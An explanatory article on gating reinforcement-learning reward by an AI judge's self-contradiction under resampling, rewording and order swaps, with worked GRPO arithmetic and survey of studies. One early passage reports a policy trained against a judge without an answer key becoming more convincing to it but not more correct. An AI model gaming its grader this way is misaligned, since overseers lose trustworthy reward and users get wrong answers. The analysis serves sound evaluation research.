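# Using an AI judge's disagreement with itself to gate reward

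## What is self-disagreement in an AI judge, and why tie reward to it?

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of other language models. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and to train models. In training, the judge's grade becomes the reward, the number that the training algorithm tries to raise. A judge disagrees with itself when it gives different verdicts on the same case although nothing relevant has changed. For example, it may choose one answer at first and the other when a developer asks again, rephrases the instructions or shows the two answers in the opposite order. Detecting self-disagreement takes only more calls to the judge, with no human labels or answer key. Researchers have therefore tried to use it as a warning that a verdict may be wrong. They apply a rule, called a gate, that uses the warning to determine how the verdict counts as reward.

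### How a judge supplies reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that earned more. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward. No such program exists for a summary or medical advice, so the older solution was to pay people to compare answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that having an AI compare them costs less than a tenth as much. The resulting policies were about equally good. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human feedback.

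The simplest judge-based reward is a score for a single answer. Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a rating from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. If the judge gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score was 7.4. They rescaled these scores to lie between −1 and 1.

A judge can also choose between two answers. In this setup, Lee and colleagues used the judge's probabilities for the replies "1" and "2" to train a separate reward model, which then scored the policy's answers. The judge's mistakes therefore affect the policy indirectly, through the reward model.

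The third form is a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called explicit aggregation, in which the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, a medical question might have two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), one important (0.7) and one optional (0.3). An answer that meets both essential criteria and the optional one gets a reward of 2.3/3.0, or 0.77. If the judge reverses its mark on one essential criterion, the same answer gets 0.43. Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall rating. This variant performed best, with a relative gain of up to 31% over a judge without a rubric on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

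In every form, the policy learns to produce answers the judge rates highly, and bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort the result, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems with their reasoning suppressed, using a judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at 0.20.

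### From reward to a change in the policy

Many of the experiments in this field use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the judge or another grader gives each a reward *r*. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

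A positive advantage makes the answer more probable in future and a negative one makes it less probable, with limits on how far one update can move the policy. Real groups are often large (16 answers in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*), but this example uses four to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a judge scores answers A to D out of ten, then is asked again about D alone and raises D's score from 5 to 9.

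| Answer | First score | Advantage | Score after asking again about D | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +1.63 | 8 | +0.63 |
| B | 6 | 0.00 | 6 | −0.63 |
| C | 5 | −0.82 | 5 | −1.26 |
| D | 5 | −0.82 | 9 | +1.26 |

The first set of scores has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.22; the second has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.58. Training on the first set would make D less likely, while training on the second would push D upwards more strongly than any other answer. Because advantage is relative, an unreliable score for one answer affects training on the whole group. B's score is the same in both sets, but B gets no push under the first and a downward push under the second.

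Relative reward also matters for gates because if all the answers in a group receive the same reward, none is above or below the mean, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks the share of such groups to measure how much usable signal a judge provides.

### Three checks on one case

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that illustrates the checks. A user asks about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot of the time, each reply with a list of tips on greetings, business cards, punctuality and gifts. GPT-4 has to choose the better list.

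*Resampling* means giving the judge the same prompt several times. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so GPT-4 may write a different comparison each time and choose a different winner. Suppose it prefers GPT-3.5's list in seven of ten runs and Vicuna's in the other three. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines the flip rate as the share of runs outside the majority, which is 30% here. Yagubyan measured an average flip rate of 13.6% across two judges, but those trials also shuffled the order of the answers, so the figure reflects both random word choice and answer order.

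*Rewording* changes the judge's instructions but not their meaning. The original prompt gives GPT-4 six criteria in one paragraph: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. An equivalent version could set them out as a list. If the majority verdict then moves from GPT-3.5's answer to Vicuna's, the change in layout caused the switch. In Yagubyan's test, a second, equivalent prompt changed a quarter of majority verdicts. The check is reliable only if the prompts are equivalent. If one left out "creativity", the judge could rightly reach a different verdict.

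*Order swap* shows the judge the same two answers in the opposite order. This is the check Zheng and colleagues ran on the case. GPT-4 chose whichever list came first as the more detailed, even though the prompt had told it not to let the order influence its decision. It cited advice on dress code and language when it chose GPT-3.5's list, and titles and eye contact when it chose Vicuna's.

Different checks catch different faults. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first will pass any amount of resampling but fail every order swap. A judge that scores one answer at a time has no order to swap, so only resampling and rewording apply. Scores also need a tolerance, because a move from 5 to 9 should count as a contradiction but a move from 7 to 8 should not.

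### Other judges, and the judge's own confidence

Many experiments that bear on the subject measure something close to self-disagreement but distinct from it, and their results do not carry over automatically.

One such signal is disagreement between different judges. Two models may each be consistent and still apply different standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual safety judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but still disagreed substantially with each other. A second judge can therefore expose an error that the first makes repeatedly, but it can also disagree when the first is right.

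Another is confidence. A judge may state it in words ("I am 90% sure"), or a developer may read it from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible verdict, which is called token-level confidence. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses token-level confidence with ratings from 1 to 5. It computes the variance of the judge's probability distribution over the five ratings and defines confidence as 1/(1 + variance). A judge with all its probability on 4 has a confidence of 1, while a judge split evenly between 3 and 5 has the same average rating but a variance of 1, so its confidence is 0.5.

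When the judge replies with only a number, token-level confidence gives nearly the same result as resampling, because the probabilities describe what repeated sampling would produce. The two can differ when the judge writes an explanation first. That explanation may largely determine the verdict, so the final token looks near-certain even though another run could have produced a different explanation and the opposite verdict. Neither measure tests whether the verdict changes when the wording or the order changes.

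### The both-orders rule

Researchers acted on judges' contradictions before they used them in training. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, to compare chatbots. To correct for judges that favoured the first answer, they called the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and declared a winner only if the same answer won both times. Conflicting verdicts counted as a tie, so neither list would win on the Japan question.

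They mention the alternative of assigning the order at random, so that the effect of position averages out over many comparisons. That can be enough for a ranking, but a gate also requires identifying which particular comparisons are doubtful, and random ordering doesn't show this.

*From Generation to Judgment*, a later survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), takes conflicting verdicts in the two orders to mean that the judge cannot confidently tell the answers apart. It reports that developers have widely adopted the swap when they produce reward signals from pairs. Zheng and colleagues had been more cautious about what consistency proves. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency under order swap from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they kept the plain prompt, partly because of cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

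### What a gate can do with a disputed verdict

A gate can *withhold* the reward, so that the disputed verdict gives no training signal. Liu and colleagues show how to do this in GRPO, although their trigger is disagreement between two judges. They replace the disputed answer's reward with the mean of the undisputed answers in its group, which makes its advantage zero. In the example above, D's reward would become the mean of 8, 6 and 5, and A, B and C would receive advantages of +1.54, −0.31 and −1.23.

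Withholding a reward differs from giving a reward of zero. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer screens, describes a system called ZeroGUI that queries its judge several times and requires a unanimous vote to reduce false passes. If a gate of that type turned every split vote into a reward of 0, D's advantage would be −1.61, the largest in magnitude in the group, and the policy would learn to avoid D because the judge's votes were split.

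The gate can instead *downweight* a verdict, which keeps it but shrinks its effect. Lee and colleagues did a version of this in 2023 to correct for position bias, querying the judge in both orders and averaging the probabilities. If the judge gives 0.8 to whichever summary comes first and 0.2 to the other, each summary averages 0.5 across the two orders, and the reward model learns no preference between them. Milder conflicts leave a weaker preference, and the method needs no threshold.

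The last option is to *escalate*, which means sending the case to a better judge or a person. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, tried this for evaluation, not training. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 80 questions, three times with the answers in each order. The researchers measured how evenly its six verdicts on each question split between win, tie and loss, and gave the most divided 20% of questions to human annotators. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. Some rise was certain, because the annotators' majority view also served as the answer key, so every escalated case was counted as correct. But escalation corrected nine verdicts among 16 questions, compared with the six or so errors expected in 16 questions picked at random.

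All three uses assume that a judge is more likely to be wrong on cases where it contradicts itself than on cases where it is consistent. How far this holds for real judges is an empirical question. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 200 are wrong, and contradicts itself on 200 cases. A gate that withholds those cases leaves an accepted set of 800 verdicts, a coverage of 80%. If 80 of the withheld verdicts were wrong, the error rate in the accepted set falls from 20% to 15%. If only 40 were wrong, the error rate stays at 20%, and the developer has made the extra calls and discarded a fifth of the training signal without improving accuracy. In that case, downweighting would weaken correct and incorrect rewards alike, and escalation would send the better judge cases that are no more likely to be wrong than average.

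Even in the favourable case, 120 wrong verdicts get through the gate. These are consistent errors, which the judge repeats under every check. The gate therefore cannot distinguish them from correct verdicts, and the policy trains on them at full strength.

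## How often do AI judges contradict themselves?

In tests that only swap the order of the answers, measured rates of self-contradiction range from about 2% for some frontier models of 2026 to 76% for a small model from 2024. Differences between the judges explain much of that gap, but so do differences in the answers they compared, the settings they ran at and how researchers counted contradictions.

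### Repeating the identical prompt

The usual measure for resampling is the flip rate, the share of runs that did not give the most common verdict. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini gave its most common verdict in only 22 of the 50 runs, a flip rate of 56%. The rate can exceed 50% because the judge could also call a tie. The median flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and the 13.6% average comes largely from the eight questions per judge with rates above 20%. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of nearly equal quality, so flip rates would probably be lower for a good answer paired with a bad one.

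The flip rate understates how often two calls will conflict. If a judge picks A in 70% of runs and B in 30%, its flip rate is 30%, but two runs differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Different ways of counting can also make similar results look far apart. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each on 761 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, at a temperature of 0.6. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words; at zero it always picks the most probable one.) The most consistent model, Qwen 3 32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. If the other 38.7% all split two to one, a third of the runs on those cases were in the minority, and the flip rate was about 13%, close to Yagubyan's 13.6%.

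Neither figure allows for luck. A judge that answers "yes" 95% of the time will mostly agree with itself even if it picks its answers at random. Haldar and Hockenmaier therefore rely mainly on Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose a judge marks the same 100 summaries as accurate or inaccurate twice, and the two runs differ on 10, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. If half of all the marks were "accurate", two marks drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If 90% of the marks were "accurate", chance disagreement would be only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and alpha would fall to 0.44, even though the runs still differ on only 10 summaries. On ordered scales, alpha can also treat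 a change in score from 1 to 5 as a larger disagreement than a change from 4 to 5.

| Judge, three runs at temperature 0.6 | Alpha, is a summary accurate? (SummaC) | Alpha, which conversation is better? (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8, and none of the three judges reached it on either task.

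Some later judges are more consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports on two that each compared the same pairs of answers to 80 difficult prompts ten times, with the order held fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate averaged 6.2% with the answers in one order and 7.6% in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5's averaged 2.9% in both. Haiku was unanimous on 92.5% of the prompts, but its flip rate on the few others averaged 38%. As in Yagubyan's data, the average was low because most cases were stable, though a few were very unstable.

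### What temperature zero hides

Setting the temperature to zero should make a judge repeat itself exactly, and it nearly does. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that 12 judges, each run five times at temperature zero, had self-agreement of at least 95.54%. In Yagubyan's test, lowering the temperature from 1 to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one question. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, where rounding and the batching of requests can change a close decision.

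Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make the judge any more certain. A judge that gives answer A a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% will both return A every time. If their answers were sampled from those probabilities, the first judge would contradict itself in about half of all pairs of runs and the second in about 2%. A gate that reruns the judge at temperature zero therefore lets through close decisions it is meant to catch.

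Turning sampling off makes a judge's verdicts steadier, but it doesn't seem to make them more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared their judges' marks on SummaC with human labels. Qwen 3 averaged 79.4% accuracy in single sampled runs, 79.2% with sampling turned off, and 80.6% with a majority vote over three sampled runs. The other two judges followed the same pattern. They conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but for each judge the drop is no larger than one standard deviation between ordinary runs. It is safer to conclude that turning sampling off brings no gain and that a majority vote brings a small one.

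### Rewording, with the noise taken out

When a judge answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to another, the change in wording may be the cause, or the judge might have changed its answer even if the prompt had stayed the same. The rate of disagreement after rewording includes both cases, so it means little until researchers know how often the judge disagrees with itself on an unchanged prompt.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built this comparison into their benchmark of 880 items. Each item goes to the judge four times, twice under one wording and twice under another. One such pair asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The measure is then a subtraction:

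effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on the repeated prompt

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it agreed with itself on 99.8% of repeats but on only 79.2% of items across wordings, an effect of −20.6 percentage points. Nearly all of its disagreement came from the wording. Averages over the judges steady enough to measure, out of 25 tested, look like this:

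| Task | Possible verdicts | Average effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Check a statement's accuracy | yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two answers | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | −3.4 points |

Coherence stands out largely because a five-point scale allows more ways to disagree. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low, the effect shrank to −7.4 points, and most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point. The two smallest effects, both on A-or-B tasks, are also less certain. Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, and after accounting for this, the researchers could not show that either effect exceeded 2 points, the smallest size they had decided to treat as meaningful.

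Newer judges vary too. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points on coherence and less than 2 on each of the other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18.0 points on coherence, but it ran at its provider's default temperature while the other judges ran at zero.

The subtraction has a weakness of its own, because noise can make a judge look insensitive to wording. Take two judges whose preference reverses when the wording changes. The first always picks A under one wording and always B under the other, so it agrees with itself on 100% of repeats and 0% across wordings, an effect of −100 points. The second picks A 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other. It agrees with itself on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of repeats and on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of comparisons across wordings, an effect of only −16 points. In general, if the judge gives verdict *k* with probability *p*ₖ under one wording and *q*ₖ under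 the other, the expected effect on that item is

−½ Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

which shrinks quickly as the two sets of probabilities flatten out.

Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from any result where the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of repeats. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash's effect on coherence was −5.4 points, slightly better than Gemini 3.7 Flash's, but they draw no conclusion from it because even at temperature zero DeepSeek agreed with itself on only 67.0% of repeats, compared with 90.2% for Gemini.

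These two sources of disagreement call for different gates. For Haiku, resampling at temperature zero would flag almost none of the coherence ratings as disputed, while rewording would flag about a fifth. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, resampling alone would flag a third, and adding rewording would raise that only to 38%. A judge's consistency also depends on how the developer runs it. When the researchers ran Haiku through an agent harness, software that submitted the items in batches and gave no control over temperature, its agreement with itself on repeated coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%.

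Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a much larger effect. They gave five judges, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, five wordings of each instruction at a temperature just above zero. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. Kappa was 0.89 over five runs of the same prompt, but when the wording changed, they report 0.24 overall and an average of 0.40 across eight kinds of judgment. Agreement across wordings was highest, at 0.69, on whether an answer was grounded in its source, and was 0.28 for open-ended ratings from 1 to 10.

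This result differs from JudgeSense's partly because Subasic and colleagues corrected for chance and often used wider scales. When they repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, kappa was only 0.39. If they had run the main experiment at that setting without this baseline, they could have mistaken ordinary noise for an effect of wording. They also had ten people rate items under the same reworded instructions and report a kappa of 0.80, but they rescaled that kappa to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison with the judges is uncertain.

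All these figures assume that the wordings are equivalent. Annotators who compared Subasic and colleagues' prompts rated them 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked that their instructions allowed the same answers with the same meanings, but did not have anyone independently confirm that each pair asked for the same judgment. They had already withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, in part because one instruction asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere. A judge that answered both wordings correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself.

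### Swapping the order

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called SAGE that needs no human labels. In a first trial on 1,120 pairs of answers, swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama3 8B. A change from a win to a tie counted as inconsistent.

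The main experiment used 650 questions with six answers each. Thirteen judges compared all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, at default temperature. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard set.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, six different authors | Inconsistent pairs, one author |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
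| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People (sample of 50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The right-hand column is more relevant to training. In GRPO, one policy writes every answer in a group, so most of the judge's comparisons are close, and close comparisons are where most flips occur. A flip rate measured on a leaderboard of different chatbots is therefore likely to be lower than the rate during training.

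For the human row, Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people among their 20 graduate students, to keep memory from influencing the results. The rates therefore include disagreement between people and do not show how often one person would contradict themselves. The researchers also did not subtract the judges' own noise. A judge that has no preference for either position but picks one answer 70% of the time would still return conflicting verdicts on 42% of swaps.

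Counting which position wins helps separate position bias from noise. A judge whose verdicts vary at random will pick the first answer both times about as often as it picks the second both times. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports these counts for pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent verdicts. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in just one, which is nearly pure position bias. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 order-dependent verdicts, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first. This split leaves more room for noise, which fits the model's poor agreement on repeated prompts in JudgeSense.

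Some frontier judges contradict themselves far less often. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that, on MT-Bench, changing the order of the answers changed 3.5% of verdicts for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.4% for GPT-5.4. But low rates on a familiar benchmark may not carry over to other material. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot replies containing advertising on six criteria. The average error under order swap was 31.4%, and the lowest for any judge was 24.4%.

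### What each check costs

Every check multiplies the number of calls to the judge.

| Check | Calls per case | What the calls provide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | One verdict |
| Resampling | 2 or more | Random wavering, if the temperature is above zero |
| Order swap | 2 | Position bias and noise, mixed |
| Rewording | 2 | Sensitivity to wording and noise, mixed |
| Rewording with repeats, as in JudgeSense | 4 | An estimate of each, averaged over many cases |

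In a GRPO run that scores 16 answers to each prompt, adding a second wording raises the number of judge calls from 16 to 32. If the judge compares every pair of answers instead, each group has 120 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 240 calls. The calls can be cheap. Feng and colleagues estimate that the 19,500 judgments in one full SAGE test cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model, compared with about $82,000 for human annotators. But a training run with 10,000 prompts and 16 answers to each needs 160,000 judgments in a single pass, before adding any consistency checks.

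Two calls also miss much of a judge's inconsistency. If a judge returns its usual verdict 90% of the time, two runs disagree in only 18% of cases, and five runs disagree in 41%. Reliably identifying the majority verdict takes even more calls. In Yagubyan's data, a single call matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three calls raised this to about 90% and 11 calls to 95%, but the less stable half of the questions needed 15 calls to reach even 90%.

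Reading the probabilities of the possible verdicts takes only one call, if the model's supplier makes them available. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that this works best when the judge does not explain itself first. When GPT-4o scored single answers, explaining first cut the average standard deviation of its score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the explanation usually improved accuracy when judges gave scores, but it made some small judges much worse at choosing directly between two answers.

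Probabilities can also make an order swap more informative. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up each answer's probabilities from the two orders, much as Lee and colleagues averaged them, instead of recording every conflict as a tie. If a judge gives answer A 90% in one order and 40% in the other, A's total is 1.3 against 0.7 for B, and A wins. A gate could use the size of that margin to measure doubt without calling the judge again.

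Other shortcuts try to predict a judge's instability from a single call. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tests linear probes, simple classifiers that use the judge's internal activations to predict whether swapping the order of the answers would change its verdict. For all four judges tested, the probes predicted flips better than a combination of other clues from the same call. The probes require access to the judge's internals, and a developer must first run enough swaps to train them.

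Subasic and colleagues trained a small language model to predict whether the first verdict would match the consensus across five wordings, so that only doubtful cases needed more calls. They estimate that this cuts the average from five calls to about two, but their calculation applies the small model's success rate on stable cases to every case. On tasks with more than two possible verdicts, the first verdict matched the consensus only 44% of the time. At that rate, the small model's published error rates imply an average of about three calls.

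## Does a contradiction mean an error or a close call?

A contradiction can be both an error and a close call. When a case has one right verdict and the judge returns two different ones, at least one of them is wrong. But the error matters little if the two answers being compared were almost equally good, and many contradictions occur on such pairs. A developer learns less from agreement than from contradiction, because a judge can repeat a wrong verdict as consistently as a right one.

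### What a contradiction proves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used contradictions to find mistakes in models whose answers people cannot check (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*). In one test, they rotated and mirrored chess boards that had no pawns and no castling, and had Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, rate each version from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). These changes don't affect who is winning, so the ratings should match. Across 200,000 positions, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. At least one rating in each conflicting set must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which.

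For a judge that chooses between A and B, the errors can be counted. Suppose a developer puts 100 cases to the judge twice, each case has one right verdict, and the judge contradicts itself on 20. Those 20 cases produced 40 verdicts, of which exactly 20 are wrong. Each of the other 80 cases produced either no errors or two. Therefore:

error rate = ½ × disagreement rate + share of cases where both verdicts are wrong

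The second term could be anything from 0 to 80%, so from the disagreement rate alone we can infer only that the error rate here is between 10% and 90%.

When a case has one right verdict, a judge's error rate over repeated runs is at least its flip rate, the share of runs that differ from its most common verdict, because the right verdict can't appear more often than the most common one. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reports an average flip rate of 6.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its average error rate on those prompts is at least 6.2% if each has one right verdict. If two answers are equally good, a judge that must pick one may contradict itself without making a meaningful mistake.

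A contradiction between two runs of the same prompt also doesn't show which verdict is right. The judge is as likely to be right and then wrong as wrong and then right, so the first verdict in a contradictory pair is wrong half the time on average. Withholding these cases therefore lowers the error rate of any judge that is right more than half the time overall. Fewer than half of the withheld verdicts may be wrong if the gated verdict is more accurate than a single run, for example because it is the majority of several.

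### Why agreement proves so little

If a judge is right about a case with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, two runs agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

For *p* = 0.95, the probability that two verdicts agree is 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%. For *p* = 0.05, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Resampling therefore can't distinguish a judge that nearly always recognises a good answer from one that nearly always accepts a bad one.

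A realistic set of cases would vary in how reliably the judge gets them right. Let *p* be the probability that a single run gives the right verdict. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, the judge is usually right on 800 (*p* = 0.95), uncertain on 100 (*p* = 0.6) and usually wrong on 100 (*p* = 0.05). A gate runs the judge twice on each case and accepts the verdict only if both runs agree.

| Cases | Number | Wrong verdicts without a gate | Verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
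|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 800 | 40 | 724 | 2 |
| Uncertain | 100 | 40 | 52 | 16 |
| Usually wrong | 100 | 95 | 91 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 175 | 867 | 108 |

The gate accepts 87% of cases and lowers the error rate from 17.5% to about 12.5%. Almost all of the improvement comes from removing occasional slips and uncertain verdicts. Nearly all the cases where the judge is usually wrong still pass, so they make up 83% of the errors among accepted cases, up from 54% before gating.

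Running the judge more often hardly helps. If the gate requires five identical verdicts, coverage drops to 71% but the error rate drops only to 11.1%, and 99% of the remaining errors come from cases where the judge is usually wrong. A majority vote over a very large number of runs would do slightly better, with 10% wrong and nothing withheld, because it would settle the uncertain cases correctly instead of discarding them. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern in terms of variance and bias. Variance, the part of a judge's error that comes from differences between runs, fell steadily as the researchers used more computation for judging, but some bias, the part that runs share, remained.

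Chang and Zhang (2026) prove a more general version in *Multi-Agent Screening*. They assume that the outputs of AI agents screening items for a human assessor depend on each item only through a shared representation of it. Repeated calls to one judge fit this description. Suppose A is truly better in 70% of certain pairs of medical answers, but the judge's representation of each pair captures only that A is longer and better organised. No rule for combining the judge's verdicts can then be wrong on fewer than 30% of those pairs, however many verdicts it uses. If A were truly better in only 30% of them, the judge would produce the same verdicts, so no statistic calculated from the verdicts could distinguish the two situations.

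In Chang and Zhang's worked example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. The pattern of nominations alone would be equally consistent with the experts accepting none of the papers or all of them. Measuring the error rate requires judgments from outside the system, but not necessarily many. By the inequality Chang and Zhang use, having someone reliable check 738 randomly chosen verdicts is enough to estimate the error rate of an accepted set to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. That number doesn't grow with the length of the training run.

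### Assumptions that would make agreement informative

Some researchers infer accuracy from agreement alone by making further assumptions about how errors arise, such as calibration. Suppose a calibrated judge picks answer A in 80% of runs on certain cases, so A is right in 80% of those cases. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A single run wrongly picks A 16% of the time and wrongly picks B another 16%, so its error rate is also 32%. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that the disagreement rate of separately trained neural networks equals their error rate if they are calibrated as a group, so researchers can estimate the error rate without an answer key.

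Kirsch and Gal (2022) replied in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error rate would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The judge in the table above isn't calibrated. It backs the wrong answer in 95% of runs on a tenth of its cases, so its disagreement rate is only 13.4% while its error rate is 17.5%.

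Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, make different assumptions. They estimated the reliability of nine small language models solely from how the models' answers agreed and differed, then used the estimates to weight the models' votes. On 1,560 questions, the weighted vote scored 76.9%, 2.0 points more than the best single model and about the same as when the weights were learned from correct answers. The proof that reliability can be estimated this way assumes at least three models that perform differently from chance, errors that are independent once the right answer is fixed, and at least three possible answers.

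When there are more than two possible answers, a model that is usually wrong can agree with itself less often than one that is usually right. If a model is right 5% of the time and splits its errors evenly between two wrong answers, two runs agree only 45% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that is right 95% of the time. A judge that chooses between A and B has only one way to be wrong, so any two wrong runs agree.

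Repeated runs of one judge also fail the independence requirement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates how strongly errors correlate between votes from the same model on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one of two answers follows the instructions better. For Qwen3 judges, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972. If a judge is wrong 30% of the time and its errors are independent, two runs will disagree on 42% of cases. With a correlation of 0.95, they will disagree on only 2.1%, so resampling will expose hardly any of the errors. Resampling would expose more of MiniMax's errors, which had correlations of 0.664 to 0.706. At the same error rate, two runs would disagree on about 13% of cases.

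Using several judges instead of one makes errors less alike. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows that when two judges disagree on a question with a right answer, at least one must be wrong. Agreement alone does not prove that they are correct, since both may have made the same mistake.

### What an order swap catches

A judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time the same prompt is resampled, but contradicts itself whenever the answers are swapped. If the order is random, half its verdicts are wrong, which is the lowest error rate possible when the disagreement rate is 100%.

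Most judges respond to both the answers and their positions, and *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates the two influences with simple arithmetic. It turns each verdict into a number, from +2 if the answer in the first position is much better to −2 if the answer in the second position is. A preference for one of the answers, *q*, changes sign when that answer moves to the other position. A bias towards a position, *b*, does not:

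verdict in the original order = *q* + *b*

verdict in the swapped order = −*q* + *b*

Half the difference between the two verdicts gives *q*, and half their sum gives *b*. If the first position wins by 2 in the original order and the result is a tie after the swap, then *q* = 1 and *b* = 1. If the first position wins by 1 both times, then *q* = 0 and *b* = 1, and the judge has shown no preference between the answers. The same position wins both times whenever the bias exceeds the preference. Bias can therefore reverse only close decisions when it is slight, but almost any decision when it is strong.

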